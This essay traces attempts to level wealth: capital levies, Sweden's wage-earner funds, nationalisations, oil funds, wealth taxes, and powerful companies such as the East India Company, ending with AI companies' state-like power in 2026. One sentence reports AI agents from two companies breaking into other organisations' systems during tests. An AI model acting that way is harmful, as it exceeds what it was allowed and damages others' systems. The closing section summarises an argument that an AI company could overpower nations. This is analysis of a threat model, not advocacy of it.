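After the First World War, several European governments tried to level wealth, as the American occupation later did in Japan, but through their own parliaments. They had huge war debts, and a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, seemed a fair way to make people whose property had survived the war pay off those debts. Austria, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland enacted levies between 1919 and 1923, and Britain debated one for years. Most of the levies raised far less than planned.

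### What delay did to the levies of the 1920s

O'Donovan (2021) explains in *One-off wealth taxes* that a one-off levy can have a much higher rate than an annual tax if the government assesses wealth as it stood on a past date, because nobody can then reduce the bill by saving less or moving money. This advantage disappears if owners see the levy coming. Eichengreen (1989) argues in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that in a democracy they always will, because property owners are sure to resist and their objections are sure to cause delay. While parliament debates, owners can send capital abroad, and the emergency that justified the levy recedes.

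In September 1919 the Italian government drafted a capital levy of 5% to 40%, due on 1 January 1920, though owners could ask to pay in instalments. The November decree lowered the top rate to 25% and gave owners thirty years to pay. An amendment the next April raised the top rate to 50% and shortened the period to twenty years for land and buildings and ten for people with mostly movable capital. Kędrzyński (2023), in *Modernization of the Fiscal System*, recounts that foreigners had meanwhile taken most of their property out of the country, and that money returned almost at once when the government exempted foreign deposits in Italian banks. The statistician Corrado Gini concluded that no state could value a nation's wealth quickly enough for a true levy to work. Eichengreen considered Italy's levy the nearest thing to a success in the 1920s, but thought it misleading to call it a capital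 levy, since owners paid it out of income over many years.

Germany was slower still. The economist Ignaz Jastrow had proposed a levy in 1916, but the law took effect only on 31 December 1919, with rates of up to 65% and instalments spread over thirty years, or fifty for farms. The levy supplied nearly a fifth of the state's revenue in 1920, before hyperinflation ruined it. In Hungary, large landowners and small farmers united against their country's levy and got it repealed. Poland's levy raised about 40% of its target.

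Czechoslovakia did better, partly because it surveyed wealth before taxing it. In 1919 the new state took a census of wealth, recorded all bank deposits and froze half of them. When parliament passed the levy in April 1920, with rates of up to 30% for individuals, the tax office already knew where the money was and the owners couldn't move the frozen deposits. The levy raised about 8% of national income, which was only about half of the planned amount by O'Donovan's account, or 60% by Kędrzyński's. It also succeeded for an uglier reason. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, quotes Eichengreen's remark that the levy was aimed at a small ethnic German minority, who were in a weak position to lobby the new state.

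Britain debated a capital levy during and after the First World War but never enacted one. In 1916 the Trades Union Congress demanded that the state conscript wealth as it had conscripted men, and the Labour Party campaigned for a levy in 1918 and 1922. The governing coalition considered a narrower levy on fortunes made during the war. Winston Churchill argued for it in cabinet because he thought losing the working class was the greatest danger to capital, but other ministers feared it would set a precedent. According to the Economics Observatory, the chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, cut the expected yield from £1,000 million to £500 million before the cabinet dropped the idea. Hansard records that Labour's J. R. Clynes responded the next day with a motion to raise more revenue from accumulated wealth.

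Capital flight had little to do with the failure of Labour's broader levy. *How can wealth be taxed?* (Daunton, 2023) describes how Labour had hoped to unite everybody who worked, including industrialists, against people who lived off investments. Opponents pointed to widows and retired shopkeepers who lived off small savings, and large and small property owners united instead. Labour also couldn't decide whether to use the money to pay off debt or to fund welfare. In its 1922 manifesto, the party promised a net yield of £150 million, but the economist Josiah Stamp estimated £42–50 million, because surrendered assets would no longer yield income tax or death duties. By 1924 the party's leaders regarded the levy as an electoral liability.

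### Whether owners believe it will happen only once

A surprise levy can still do damage if people expect another one. Suppose a government takes 20% of all wealth, and investors then think there is a one in ten chance each year that it will do so again. They expect to lose an average of 2% a year, so they will save and invest roughly as if they faced a permanent 2% wealth tax. In an article for the IMF (2013), the economist Michael Keen thought a levy was likely to be very distorting because a government that breaks one expectation might also break others, for instance by suddenly refusing to let firms deduct the cost of past investments.

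O'Donovan thinks this fear is exaggerated. Surveys of the post-war levies found no serious credibility problems, because everyone could see that a world war was an exceptional event. Democracies have also shown little willingness to tax the rich repeatedly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland and Ireland both extended temporary taxes on wealth, faced a backlash and soon let them expire.

This defence works for wars and pandemics but is much weaker for advanced AI. Automation would continue after the levy, ownership would soon start to concentrate again, and the government would have the same reason to act as before. Investors would be right to expect a second levy. A government could avoid this problem by announcing a permanent tax from the start, but would lose the advantage of surprise.

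### Which levies raised substantial sums

Several elected governments in Europe did better with capital levies than Eichengreen's conclusion suggests. He concluded that levies succeed only in places like occupied Japan, where an outside power had suspended much of the democratic process, but Japan was the only case after 1945 that he examined. Belgium's levy had a flat rate of only 5% but raised about 21% of a year's national income, according to Brassac, and two related taxes on wartime profits raised another 10%. The Dutch levies raised some 15% of national income in 1948 alone. West Germany's levy, described earlier, was larger than either.

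These governments had learned from the 1920s. Belgium passed its law in October 1945 but assessed wealth as it had stood a year earlier. Exchange controls kept money in the country, and several governments had just replaced their currencies or frozen bank accounts, which showed them who held what. Because some owners were rich but short of cash, Belgium and France let companies pay in their own shares, and France set up a state investment company to hold them. Japan discouraged people from undervaluing their property by reserving the right to buy it at the declared price.

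So democracy was not the obstacle Eichengreen thought it was. But the war had created the helpful conditions, and a country with open capital markets could not freeze its bank accounts without causing the panic it wanted to prevent.

A broad levy at a low rate is a good way to pay off a debt, but it does little to level wealth because it takes a small amount from each of many people. Brassac estimates that France's 1945 levy would have reduced the top 1%'s share of wealth by 1.3 percentage points if every owner had paid the whole bill at once out of capital. The real effect was smaller because the rich mostly paid from income.

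### The Swedish plan to transfer companies to their workers

In the 1970s, trade unions in Sweden, one of the richest and most peaceful countries in the world, proposed a plan more ambitious than any levy. It began as a solution to a wage problem. The main union confederation, LO, bargained for equal pay for equal work whether or not an employer was profitable, so workers in the most successful firms accepted less than their employers could have paid. *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s*, published by nordics.info, explains that this produced a windfall for those firms' shareholders.

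LO asked its economist Rudolf Meidner to find a remedy. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, gives three aims: to support the policy of equal pay, to counteract the concentration of wealth that arises when firms finance their growth from profits, and to give employees more influence over the economy. He and his colleague Anna Hedborg proposed that every company above a threshold of 50 or 100 employees should issue new shares each year worth 20% of its profits and give them to union-run funds. No money would leave the firm. The funds could never sell the shares, and no worker would have an individual claim on them.

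The effect on ownership is a matter of dilution. If a firm's profits are a fraction r of its equity, it issues new shares worth 0.2r of the existing ones every year. After t years the old owners hold

1 / (1 + 0.2r)^t

of the company. With profits at 10% of equity, the number of shares grows 2% a year and the old owners' part falls to half after 35 years. At 20% it takes about 18. LO's own table, which Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, reproduces, is slightly more cautious about the most profitable firms:

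| Years | Funds' share, profits at 5% | Profits at 10% | Profits at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 52% |
| 35 | 29% | 49% | 72% |
| 50 | 38% | 62% | 84% |

Employees could gain control of a company well before they held a majority of the votes, because 17% is often enough when there are thousands of small shareholders. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* mentions a projection that Volvo's employees would have had working control within five years.

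The old owners stood to lose control of their firms, but they would not have become poorer in absolute terms. If a firm earned 10% a year and reinvested all of it, their stake would still have grown by 8% a year, to nearly fifteen times its original value after 35 years. Financially, the plan resembled a 20% tax on profits, and firms could deduct it from their ordinary tax.

The plan required new shares instead of cash because a fund with cash could buy only what owners chose to sell, and they could stop selling as soon as the fund became a threat. Only 130 of roughly 100,000 Swedish joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange, and only 3–6% of the listed shares changed hands in a year. A public wealth fund would face the same problem if it tried to buy into AI companies with closely held voting shares.

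### How the plan shrank

About 18,000 union members answered a survey on the proposal in the autumn of 1975, and an overwhelming majority liked it. LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, and the delegates broke into the *Internationale*. In his book, Meidner says more cautiously that the congress accepted his report as a basis for further work. Three months after the congress, the Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power for the first time in 44 years.

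While the party was in opposition, it and the unions negotiated the plan away in stages. Their joint proposal of 1978 guaranteed the 20% transfer for only five years and added the aim of increasing investment. The party's leaders rejected even that. In 1981 Kjell-Olof Feldt, the future finance minister, produced a version in which firms would pay in cash, and only from profits above a normal level, which could cut the amount by two thirds. The bill of 1983 stopped all contributions after seven years and limited each of five funds to 8% of any company, so together they could hold at most 40%.

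Business opposition grew as the plan got weaker. By Ikebe's figures, the employers' confederation planned to spend about 1.4 million kronor against the funds in 1978. In 1982 employers spent around 60 million, more than all the political parties together spent on that year's election. On 4 October 1983 some 75,000 people, many of them small business owners who had come on chartered buses and trains, marched through Stockholm against the funds. During the parliamentary debate on Feldt's bill, a press photographer caught him writing a rhyme that called the funds "shit". Parliament passed the law that December by 164 votes to 158.

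The funds collected money from 1984 to 1990 and bought shares like any other investor. A centre-right government dissolved them in 1992, and much of the money went to research foundations.

Ikebe disputes the usual explanation, which is the power of organised business, and the dates support him. The party leaders had rejected the radical version by 1978, when the business campaign had barely started, because they believed in a mixed economy with private owners. Many union members were enthusiastic, but they had no independent organisation through which to defy the party. Still, the leaders may have rejected the plan partly because they expected to lose a fight over it. The campaign also seems to have affected what came later. Opponents of union-run funds outnumbered supporters by 13 percentage points in 1979 and by 39 in 1982, which made the funds very easy to abolish.

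Weaker schemes of the same kind have lasted. France has required larger firms to share profits with their employees since 1967, when de Gaulle's conservative government introduced the law over the unions' objections. Quebec's main union confederation started an investment fund in 1983 that relies on workers' voluntary savings and a tax credit, and by 2020 it held 15.6 billion Canadian dollars. Both schemes give workers accounts in their own names without threatening anyone's control of a company.

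### Britain bought its industries at full price

Britain's Labour government of 1945–51 quickly changed who controlled industry. It took over the Bank of England in 1946, coal in 1947, the railways and electricity in 1948, gas in 1949 and most of the steel industry in 1951. Together, these enterprises employed about two million people.

The owners lost their companies but not their wealth, because the state compensated them with government bonds. For example, someone with £100 of Bank of England stock had been receiving a dividend of £12 a year. In exchange for that stock, the state gave them £400 of government stock paying 3%, which is also £12 a year.

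Such an exchange makes nobody richer or poorer on the day. Private owners hold bonds instead of shares, and the state has a company and an equal debt. The public gains later only if the company earns more than the interest on the bonds, which coal and the railways mostly didn't. Inflation did more for the public. Prices rose more than fourfold between 1948 and 1975, so the interest paid to an investor who kept the bonds throughout lost over three quarters of its purchasing power. But anyone could sell the bonds and buy other shares. As Daunton describes, the government relied mainly on other tools to reduce fortunes, such as death duties of 75% and low interest rates.

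The Labour government made few determined enemies because it had paid the owners of the industries it nationalised. When the Conservatives returned to power in 1951, they sold back most of the steel industry and part of road haulage, which private investors wanted. They left the rest in public ownership for about thirty years, then privatised gas, electricity, coal and the railways in the 1980s and 1990s.

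Compensation would be a larger problem with AI companies. A fair price for a company includes the profits that investors expect it to make. If markets already expected an AI company to earn a large part of the world's income, a state that paid the market price would give its shareholders the value of that income in advance. Nationalisation with compensation levels wealth only if the asset turns out to be worth more than investors thought when the state bought it.

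### Oil that belonged to the public from the start

In 1963, before anyone had found oil in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, Norway's government declared that whatever lay under the seabed belonged to the state. The first large discovery followed in 1969. Companies could drill under licence, but the state took part in the fields through its own company and taxed oil profits heavily, now at a rate of 78%. Oil companies accept this because the profit left after tax is still worth having and because they can't move the oil field elsewhere.

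Since 1996 Norway's government has put its surplus oil revenue into a public wealth fund that invests only abroad. By late 2025 the fund was worth over 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion, which is around $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Since 2001 governments of left and right have followed a rule to spend no more than the fund's expected real return, originally 4% a year and now 3%.

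Alaska made a similar claim. Its biggest oil field lay on land that already belonged to the state, and in 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could use some of those earnings for government spending, 83% of voters said no.

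The dividend has been less secure than the fund because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could set it annually like any other expense. The dividend for 2025 was 1,000 dollars, the same amount as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. The fund has grown to over 80 billion dollars. This supports the earlier point that property is harder to take back than a payment, though here the state owns the property and citizens are paid only by custom.

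Both funds kept a new source of wealth from becoming private, but took nothing from existing fortunes. This was politically much easier than levelling existing wealth, because the people who would otherwise have become rich didn't yet know who they were. But it didn't guarantee a good result. Many states own their oil, and in some of them the rulers have kept most of the proceeds. Britain taxed its North Sea oil but spent the revenue as it came in instead of building a fund.

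It may soon be too late for governments to take the easier course of claiming a share of AI capital before it has private owners. The leading AI companies already have shareholders, who have paid high prices because they expect very large profits. A government could still make an early claim on things that nobody owns yet, such as a fixed percentage of the shares in future companies, or rights to resources that become valuable only with cheap robots.

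### Annual wealth taxes and the people who avoid them

An annual tax on net wealth is the most direct way for an elected government to limit large fortunes, but most governments that tried one have repealed it. Daunton counts twelve countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, with such a tax in 1990 and four by 2018. Austria, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands dropped theirs between 1994 and 2001, and Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden did so in 2006 and 2007. France was the most recent to repeal its wealth tax, replacing it in 2018 with a tax on real estate. The number was back to four in 2025 (Norway, Spain, Switzerland and Colombia), but only because Colombia had joined the OECD.

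Sweden weakened its wealth tax before abolishing it. In 1997 the government exempted the controlling shareholders of listed companies to keep business owners in the country. The tax then fell on people with a good house and some savings while sparing several of the richest families, and few voters regretted its abolition.

How much owners avoid a wealth tax depends heavily on what the tax office can see. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Marius Brülhart and colleagues, 2022) compared Swiss cantons, which set their own rates, and found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving between cantons, and another fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so much of it was probably wealth that people had been hiding, as Swiss banks don't report domestic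 clients' accounts to the tax authorities.

That is a very large response, but a higher rate can still raise more revenue. If a canton raised its rate from 0.5% to 1.5% and reported wealth fell by 30%, which is the same response in reverse, revenue from the tax would double.

Wealthy people move more readily to avoid a wealth tax when they can stay in the same country, because moving abroad is harder. Spain lets its regions waive the national wealth tax, and Madrid waived all of it. David Agrawal, Dirk Foremny and Clara Martínez-Toledano found that within about five years the number of wealthy people there had risen by 10% relative to other regions. In 2022 the national government added a second tax on fortunes above three million euros, which people can't avoid by moving to Madrid. For moves abroad, Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024) estimate from Scandinavian records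 that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy residents by about 2%.

An average like that can mislead, because a few people own so much. Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1% in 2022, and the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than thirty very rich Norwegians who left that year, more than in the previous thirteen years combined. Daunton cites reports that the state lost revenue as a result. Norway responded in 2024 by tightening its exit tax, so people who leave must pay tax within twelve years on the gains they made while living there. The wealth tax was a main issue in the 2025 election, and the government that defended it won.

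None of the surviving wealth taxes is heavy enough to level wealth much. Norway's brings in about 1% of all tax revenue. A fortune that earns 5% a year and is taxed at 1.1% still grows by 3.9% a year if the owner spends nothing.

### Which designs outlasted the governments that made them

The Norwegian and Alaskan funds and Switzerland's wealth taxes survived when their opponents took office, as did most of Britain's nationalised industries, at least for a generation. To undo any of these, a new government would have had to give up something it wanted. Norway's fund now pays for about a fifth of the state budget, whichever parties are in power. Swiss cantons depend on their wealth taxes whatever their politics, and the wealthy tolerate these taxes partly because Switzerland doesn't tax most private gains on shares. Any Alaskan politician who cuts the dividend has to justify it to every household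 in the state.

The wage-earner funds had no such protection. No Swede received a payment from them or had an account in them, so nobody lost anything noticeable in 1992. Meidner had ruled out individual accounts because workers would have sold their shares and the old owners could have bought them. His reasoning about ownership was sound, but without individual accounts the funds had no defenders outside the unions.

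A completed capital levy is hard to undo because a later government would have to give the money back. The British government did refund David Lloyd George's land taxes in 1920, about ten years after he introduced them, but refunds are expensive. A levy that is over in two or three years also gives its opponents only one election in which to stop it.

Gradual plans have to survive many elections. Sweden voted every three years at the time, so the original Meidner plan needed about twelve favourable elections in a row to transfer a majority of a firm that earned 10% on its equity. If each had an 80% chance of going the plan's way, the chance that all twelve would was about 7%. Faster growth would shorten the wait. In a firm that earned 30%, the same rule would transfer a majority in about twelve years, or four elections, and the chance of four favourable results at the same odds would be 41%.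 High returns make a fixed annual wealth tax almost irrelevant, but they speed up a transfer of new shares, which grows with profits.

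## Case histories of states and companies that held state-like power

The companies that Swedish unions and Britain's Labour government wanted to own could lobby and advertise, but they had no soldiers. A few companies have held state-like power, meaning they could do what normally only governments do, such as use force, make binding rules or withhold a service the state cannot replace. If AI companies gained such power, a parliamentary majority might no longer be enough to level capital. Governments have subdued powerful companies before, but usually to control them rather than to level wealth, and the owners often kept their money.

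### How Parliament subdued the East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter that gave them the sole right to England's trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops won control of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor let it collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian. It also had influence in Parliament, where many members held its shares and some of its former officials bought seats with fortunes they had made in India. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest of Bengal, paid for the election of several friends and relatives.

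Parliament first gained real power over the East India Company when the company ran out of money. The directors had raised the dividend because they expected huge revenues from Bengal, but wars and corrupt officials consumed much of the revenue. In 1770 a famine in Bengal killed at least a million people, and possibly as many as ten million. Then a banking panic in 1772 left the company unable to renew its loans. The government lent it £1.4 million, and in return Parliament capped the dividend until the company had repaid the loan, named a governor-general and council to run Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue and war.

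The later steps also came when the company needed something or had lost control.

| Year | What forced the issue | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | It needed a loan | Freedom to set dividends and to govern Bengal unsupervised |
| 1784 | Wars had left it short of money again | The final say on war, diplomacy and revenue, to a board of ministers |
| 1813 | Its charter was about to expire | Its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
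| 1833 | Its charter was about to expire | The rest of its trade, including the China monopoly |
| 1858 | A revolt had swept northern India | Its territories and its army |

In 1783 ministers proposed a bolder plan, which would have put the whole company under commissioners chosen by Parliament and given them control of its well-paid jobs in India. The company campaigned against the bill, and King George III let it be known that he would consider any lord who voted for it an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the ministers. William Pitt's milder act of 1784 left most of the jobs under the control of the company's directors.

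The East India Company's shareholders did well when Parliament ended its trade in 1833. Parliament promised them £10.50 a year on every £100 of stock for at least forty years, and £200 whenever it bought the stock back, which it did in 1874. At an interest rate of 4%, that promise was worth about £250 in 1834. The money came from taxes on Indians, who had no say. The Crown took over the company's rule of India after the revolt of 1857 and its suppression, which killed thousands of Britons and probably hundreds of thousands of Indians. Parliament was also lenient with private fortunes. In 1773 the Commons investigated the £234,000 that Clive had received in Bengal and let him keep it.

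The East India Company's army was of little use against Parliament. It was months away by sea, its Indian soldiers had no reason to fight Britain on behalf of shareholders, and it relied on the Royal Navy. The company's directors, warehouses and charter were all in London. The charter also had an expiry date, so from 1793 the company had to bargain for its existence every twenty years. Modern companies rarely have to do this, because the law lets them exist indefinitely.

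### Standard Oil's owners after the break-up

Breaking up a company, a common proposal for reducing its power, doesn't by itself make its owners poorer. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90% of America's oil. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in all 34 of the resulting companies, so John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each.

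Standard Oil's shares soared after the break-up. By common estimates, Rockefeller's fortune grew from around 300 million dollars in 1911 to 900 million two years later. Cars were creating new demand for petrol, and investors could now see the accounts of the separate businesses, some of which were worth far more than anyone had thought. The break-up didn't cause all of this rise, and competition may later have kept profits lower than a monopoly would have earned. But it clearly didn't level wealth. The American occupiers of Japan went further with the zaibatsu by making the families give up their shares.

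Splitting a leading AI company in the same way could reduce its state-like power, since no single successor could coerce a government. But its founders would own the same fraction of each successor as they had owned of the original company.

### Oil fields and the obsolescing bargain

Governments that nationalised oil took the asset itself, with mixed success. In 1938 foreign oil companies in Mexico refused to pay a wage award upheld by the country's highest court, and President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them. The companies organised a boycott. The United States wanted Mexico's friendship as a world war approached, so it pressed for compensation and did not send troops. In 1942 a joint commission valued the American companies' property at about 24 million dollars, a small fraction of what they had claimed.

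Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. The British government owned just over half of the company and had been collecting more from it in tax than Iran received in royalties. The company withdrew its engineers, the other large oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil, and Iran's exports nearly stopped. Fields in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia replaced the lost supply. In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Iran kept formal ownership of its oil, but a consortium of Western companies ran the industry and took half the profits.

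Twenty years later the same companies lost to host governments nearly everywhere. During the 1970s Algeria, Libya, Iraq, Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia took over most or all of their oil industries. These countries now had their own engineers, oil was scarce enough for buyers to compete for it, and Britain had withdrawn its forces from the Gulf.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called the underlying process the obsolescing bargain. A company has the most leverage before it invests, because the government wants its money and skill. Once the company has built something it can't move, the government can demand better terms. Suppose an oil field costs 10 billion dollars to develop, brings in 3 billion a year and costs 0.5 billion a year to run. A company that wants a 15% return needs 1.5 billion a year after running costs, so before it invests the government can ask for at most 1 billion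 a year. After the field is built, the company is better off staying than leaving as long as it covers its running costs, so the government can demand up to 2.5 billion a year.

Companies can slow their loss of leverage over a host government by keeping control of something it needs. In 1951 Iran had the wells but couldn't sell much oil, because the oil companies still controlled the tankers, the buyers and the expertise. A company also keeps leverage if its technology changes quickly, because the host government will want the next version.

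The terms of compensation mattered as much as the takeover. Governments that nationalised oil companies in the 1970s often paid close to book value, which covers equipment less depreciation but not the oil in the ground. If an AI company had a market value of $1 trillion and equipment on its books at $100 billion, shareholders paid on those terms would lose 90% of the value of their shares. They would lose nothing if they were paid what their shares were worth, as owners were in the British nationalisations of 1945–51.

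### When governments seize

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that from 1960 to 2006, governments worldwide were more likely to nationalise oil assets when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. They measured institutions by how democratic a country was and how tightly its laws and other bodies constrained the head of government. They explain on VoxEU that the link with institutions also held within individual countries over time, with a given country more likely to expropriate when its own institutions weakened.

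Seizing an oil field is puzzling because a tax could leave both sides better off. Suppose a company can earn 100 from a field, while the government could earn only 70 by running it. A tax of 80 would leave the government better off than seizure and the company better off than losing the field. Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin argue in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, an earlier version of the study, that the company can't commit to paying high taxes and the government can't commit to leaving the field alone. When oil prices are high, both have more to gain from breaking a deal.

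Very large AI profits would make seizure more tempting, as a high oil price does. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, has stronger courts and legislatures than most countries that seized oil fields. Strong institutions also held back the land seizures that Albertus studied. The oil companies were usually foreign, and their shareholders had no votes in the countries that seized the wells. American AI companies are in the same position abroad, but at home their owners can vote, sue and pay for campaigns.

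### China's curbs on its technology companies

China has shown how quickly a state can subdue large companies without taking them over. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised its financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities halted the sale of shares in his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest such sale in history. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it had sold shares in New York. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

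The companies hardly resisted. They had no armed force, their executives and most of their customers lived in China, and no independent court or legislature could delay the government. In some cases the state also took a stake of about 1% in a subsidiary, with a board seat that let it influence decisions.

Alibaba lost about four fifths of its market value in two years, and several of China's largest fortunes shrank. This lowered wealth at the top as a stock-market crash does, and small shareholders lost money too. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes, but the government didn't distribute their shares to anyone. It wanted to make the companies obey more than it wanted to reduce inequality. It eased the pressure once growth slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting with business leaders.

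### What AI companies own and what they need

At the end of 2026 no leading AI company has an army, and each depends on things a government can cut off. The table compares these companies with the East India Company just before its first bailout and with an oil company operating abroad just before the nationalisations of the 1970s.

| | East India Company, 1772 | Foreign oil company, 1970 | Leading American AI company, late 2026 |
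|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Its own army | Only its home government's | None, though armies use its software |
| Fixed assets | Forts and warehouses | Wells, pipelines, refineries | Data centres, often rented |
| What it needs from the state | Charter, loans, naval protection | Drilling rights | Building permits, grid connections, export permission |
| What the state needs from it | Revenue, the government of Bengal | Expertise, tankers, buyers | AI models for soldiers and intelligence agencies |
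| Political influence | Shareholders and ex-officials in Parliament | Lobbying, mostly at home | Lobbying and campaign committees |
| Ability to leave | Poor, since its charter was British | Good, but without the oil | Staff and software could go, data centres couldn't |

The physical assets fit Vernon's theory well. A data centre takes years to plan, needs a grid connection as large as a city's, and is useless without power. Its chips come from a few suppliers whose exports governments already restrict. But the bargain may not turn against AI companies as fast as it did against oil companies, because the equipment ages quickly. At the 30% yearly loss of value in Albrecht's example, a seized data centre would keep only about a third of its value after three years. The new owner would soon need more chips and better models.

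The models are far more mobile. One with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. But to sell its use to millions of people, the company would need huge amounts of computing power in another country, whose government would then have the leverage. The company would also need its own government's permission, since the United States has already applied export controls to AI models.

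AI companies most resemble the East India Company in their political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised about 125 million dollars in 2025 from donors such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group on the other side. Because the companies disagreed about regulation, their spending achieved less than it might have. They would have more reason to unite against a plan to take their shares.

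### Governments have tested their power over AI companies

The clearest test so far came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline the same day, although it objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and followed no fair process (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The ban lasted nearly three weeks and ended after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate on rules for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose it. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request.

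The US government moved to review new AI models without a licensing law. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model, and President Trump's executive order of June set up only a voluntary review. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that officials told the largest developers in August that the government would review new models, though the government exempted open models, which anyone can download and alter.

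Governments elsewhere have weaker tools. Some European lawmakers said the June order proved that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries used. The European Commission can investigate AI developers under the EU's AI Act and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. During tests, AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission's power to act is in dispute because the law exempts research. Even the maximum fine would barely affect the distribution of wealth. If a company's shares are worth twenty times its yearly sales, a fine of 3% of sales is 0.15% of its value.

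### The dispute over military use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of military contracts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts split because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views and blocked a government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

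The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. In doing so, the court described a private company with state-like power, able to withhold something an army depends on. The court said the army could stop buying from the company. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business.

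Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

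Replacing the models was harder than banning them. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the instruction for now. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, used Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and was testing whether the model could break into foreign ones. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency had been cut off. The agency was still using Anthropic's products in August. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

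The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Late that month, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The Pentagon could at least turn to competitors, and said it had integrated one of Google's models within four days of its commercial release.

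The American government can punish any one AI company, with some harm to itself, because others offer much the same service. It would find it much harder to do without all of them at once.

### The case that AI companies are becoming state-like

Toh and Mullins see the Anthropic dispute as part of a longer loss of government control. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which American industry made weapons, down to prices, wages and the allocation of scarce materials. From the 1970s the government increasingly outsourced technology development and gave up much of its own capacity. It now rents AI that it can't fully inspect. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, a platform the military uses to choose targets, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it back. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts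 Reveal*, reports that records The Intercept sued to obtain show close military ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

A company may escape levelling without defying the government if the government comes to see the company's interests as its own. *The Charter* (Herbst 2026) raises this possibility about the weapons maker Anduril. In October 2026 President Trump said that taxpayers would receive a 40% stake in the company's new shipyard, but he didn't explain how this would work. The state might be taking control of a private company, or the two might be merging. Either way, a government that relies on its weapons suppliers in wartime would have as little reason to expropriate them as Latin American rulers had to expropriate the landowners they depended on, even if it already owned a lot of shares.

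In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a more drastic argument about a company that pulls far ahead of the others. She notes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies, for example, use it to find security flaws before attackers do. This dependence is manageable while several companies are within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability.

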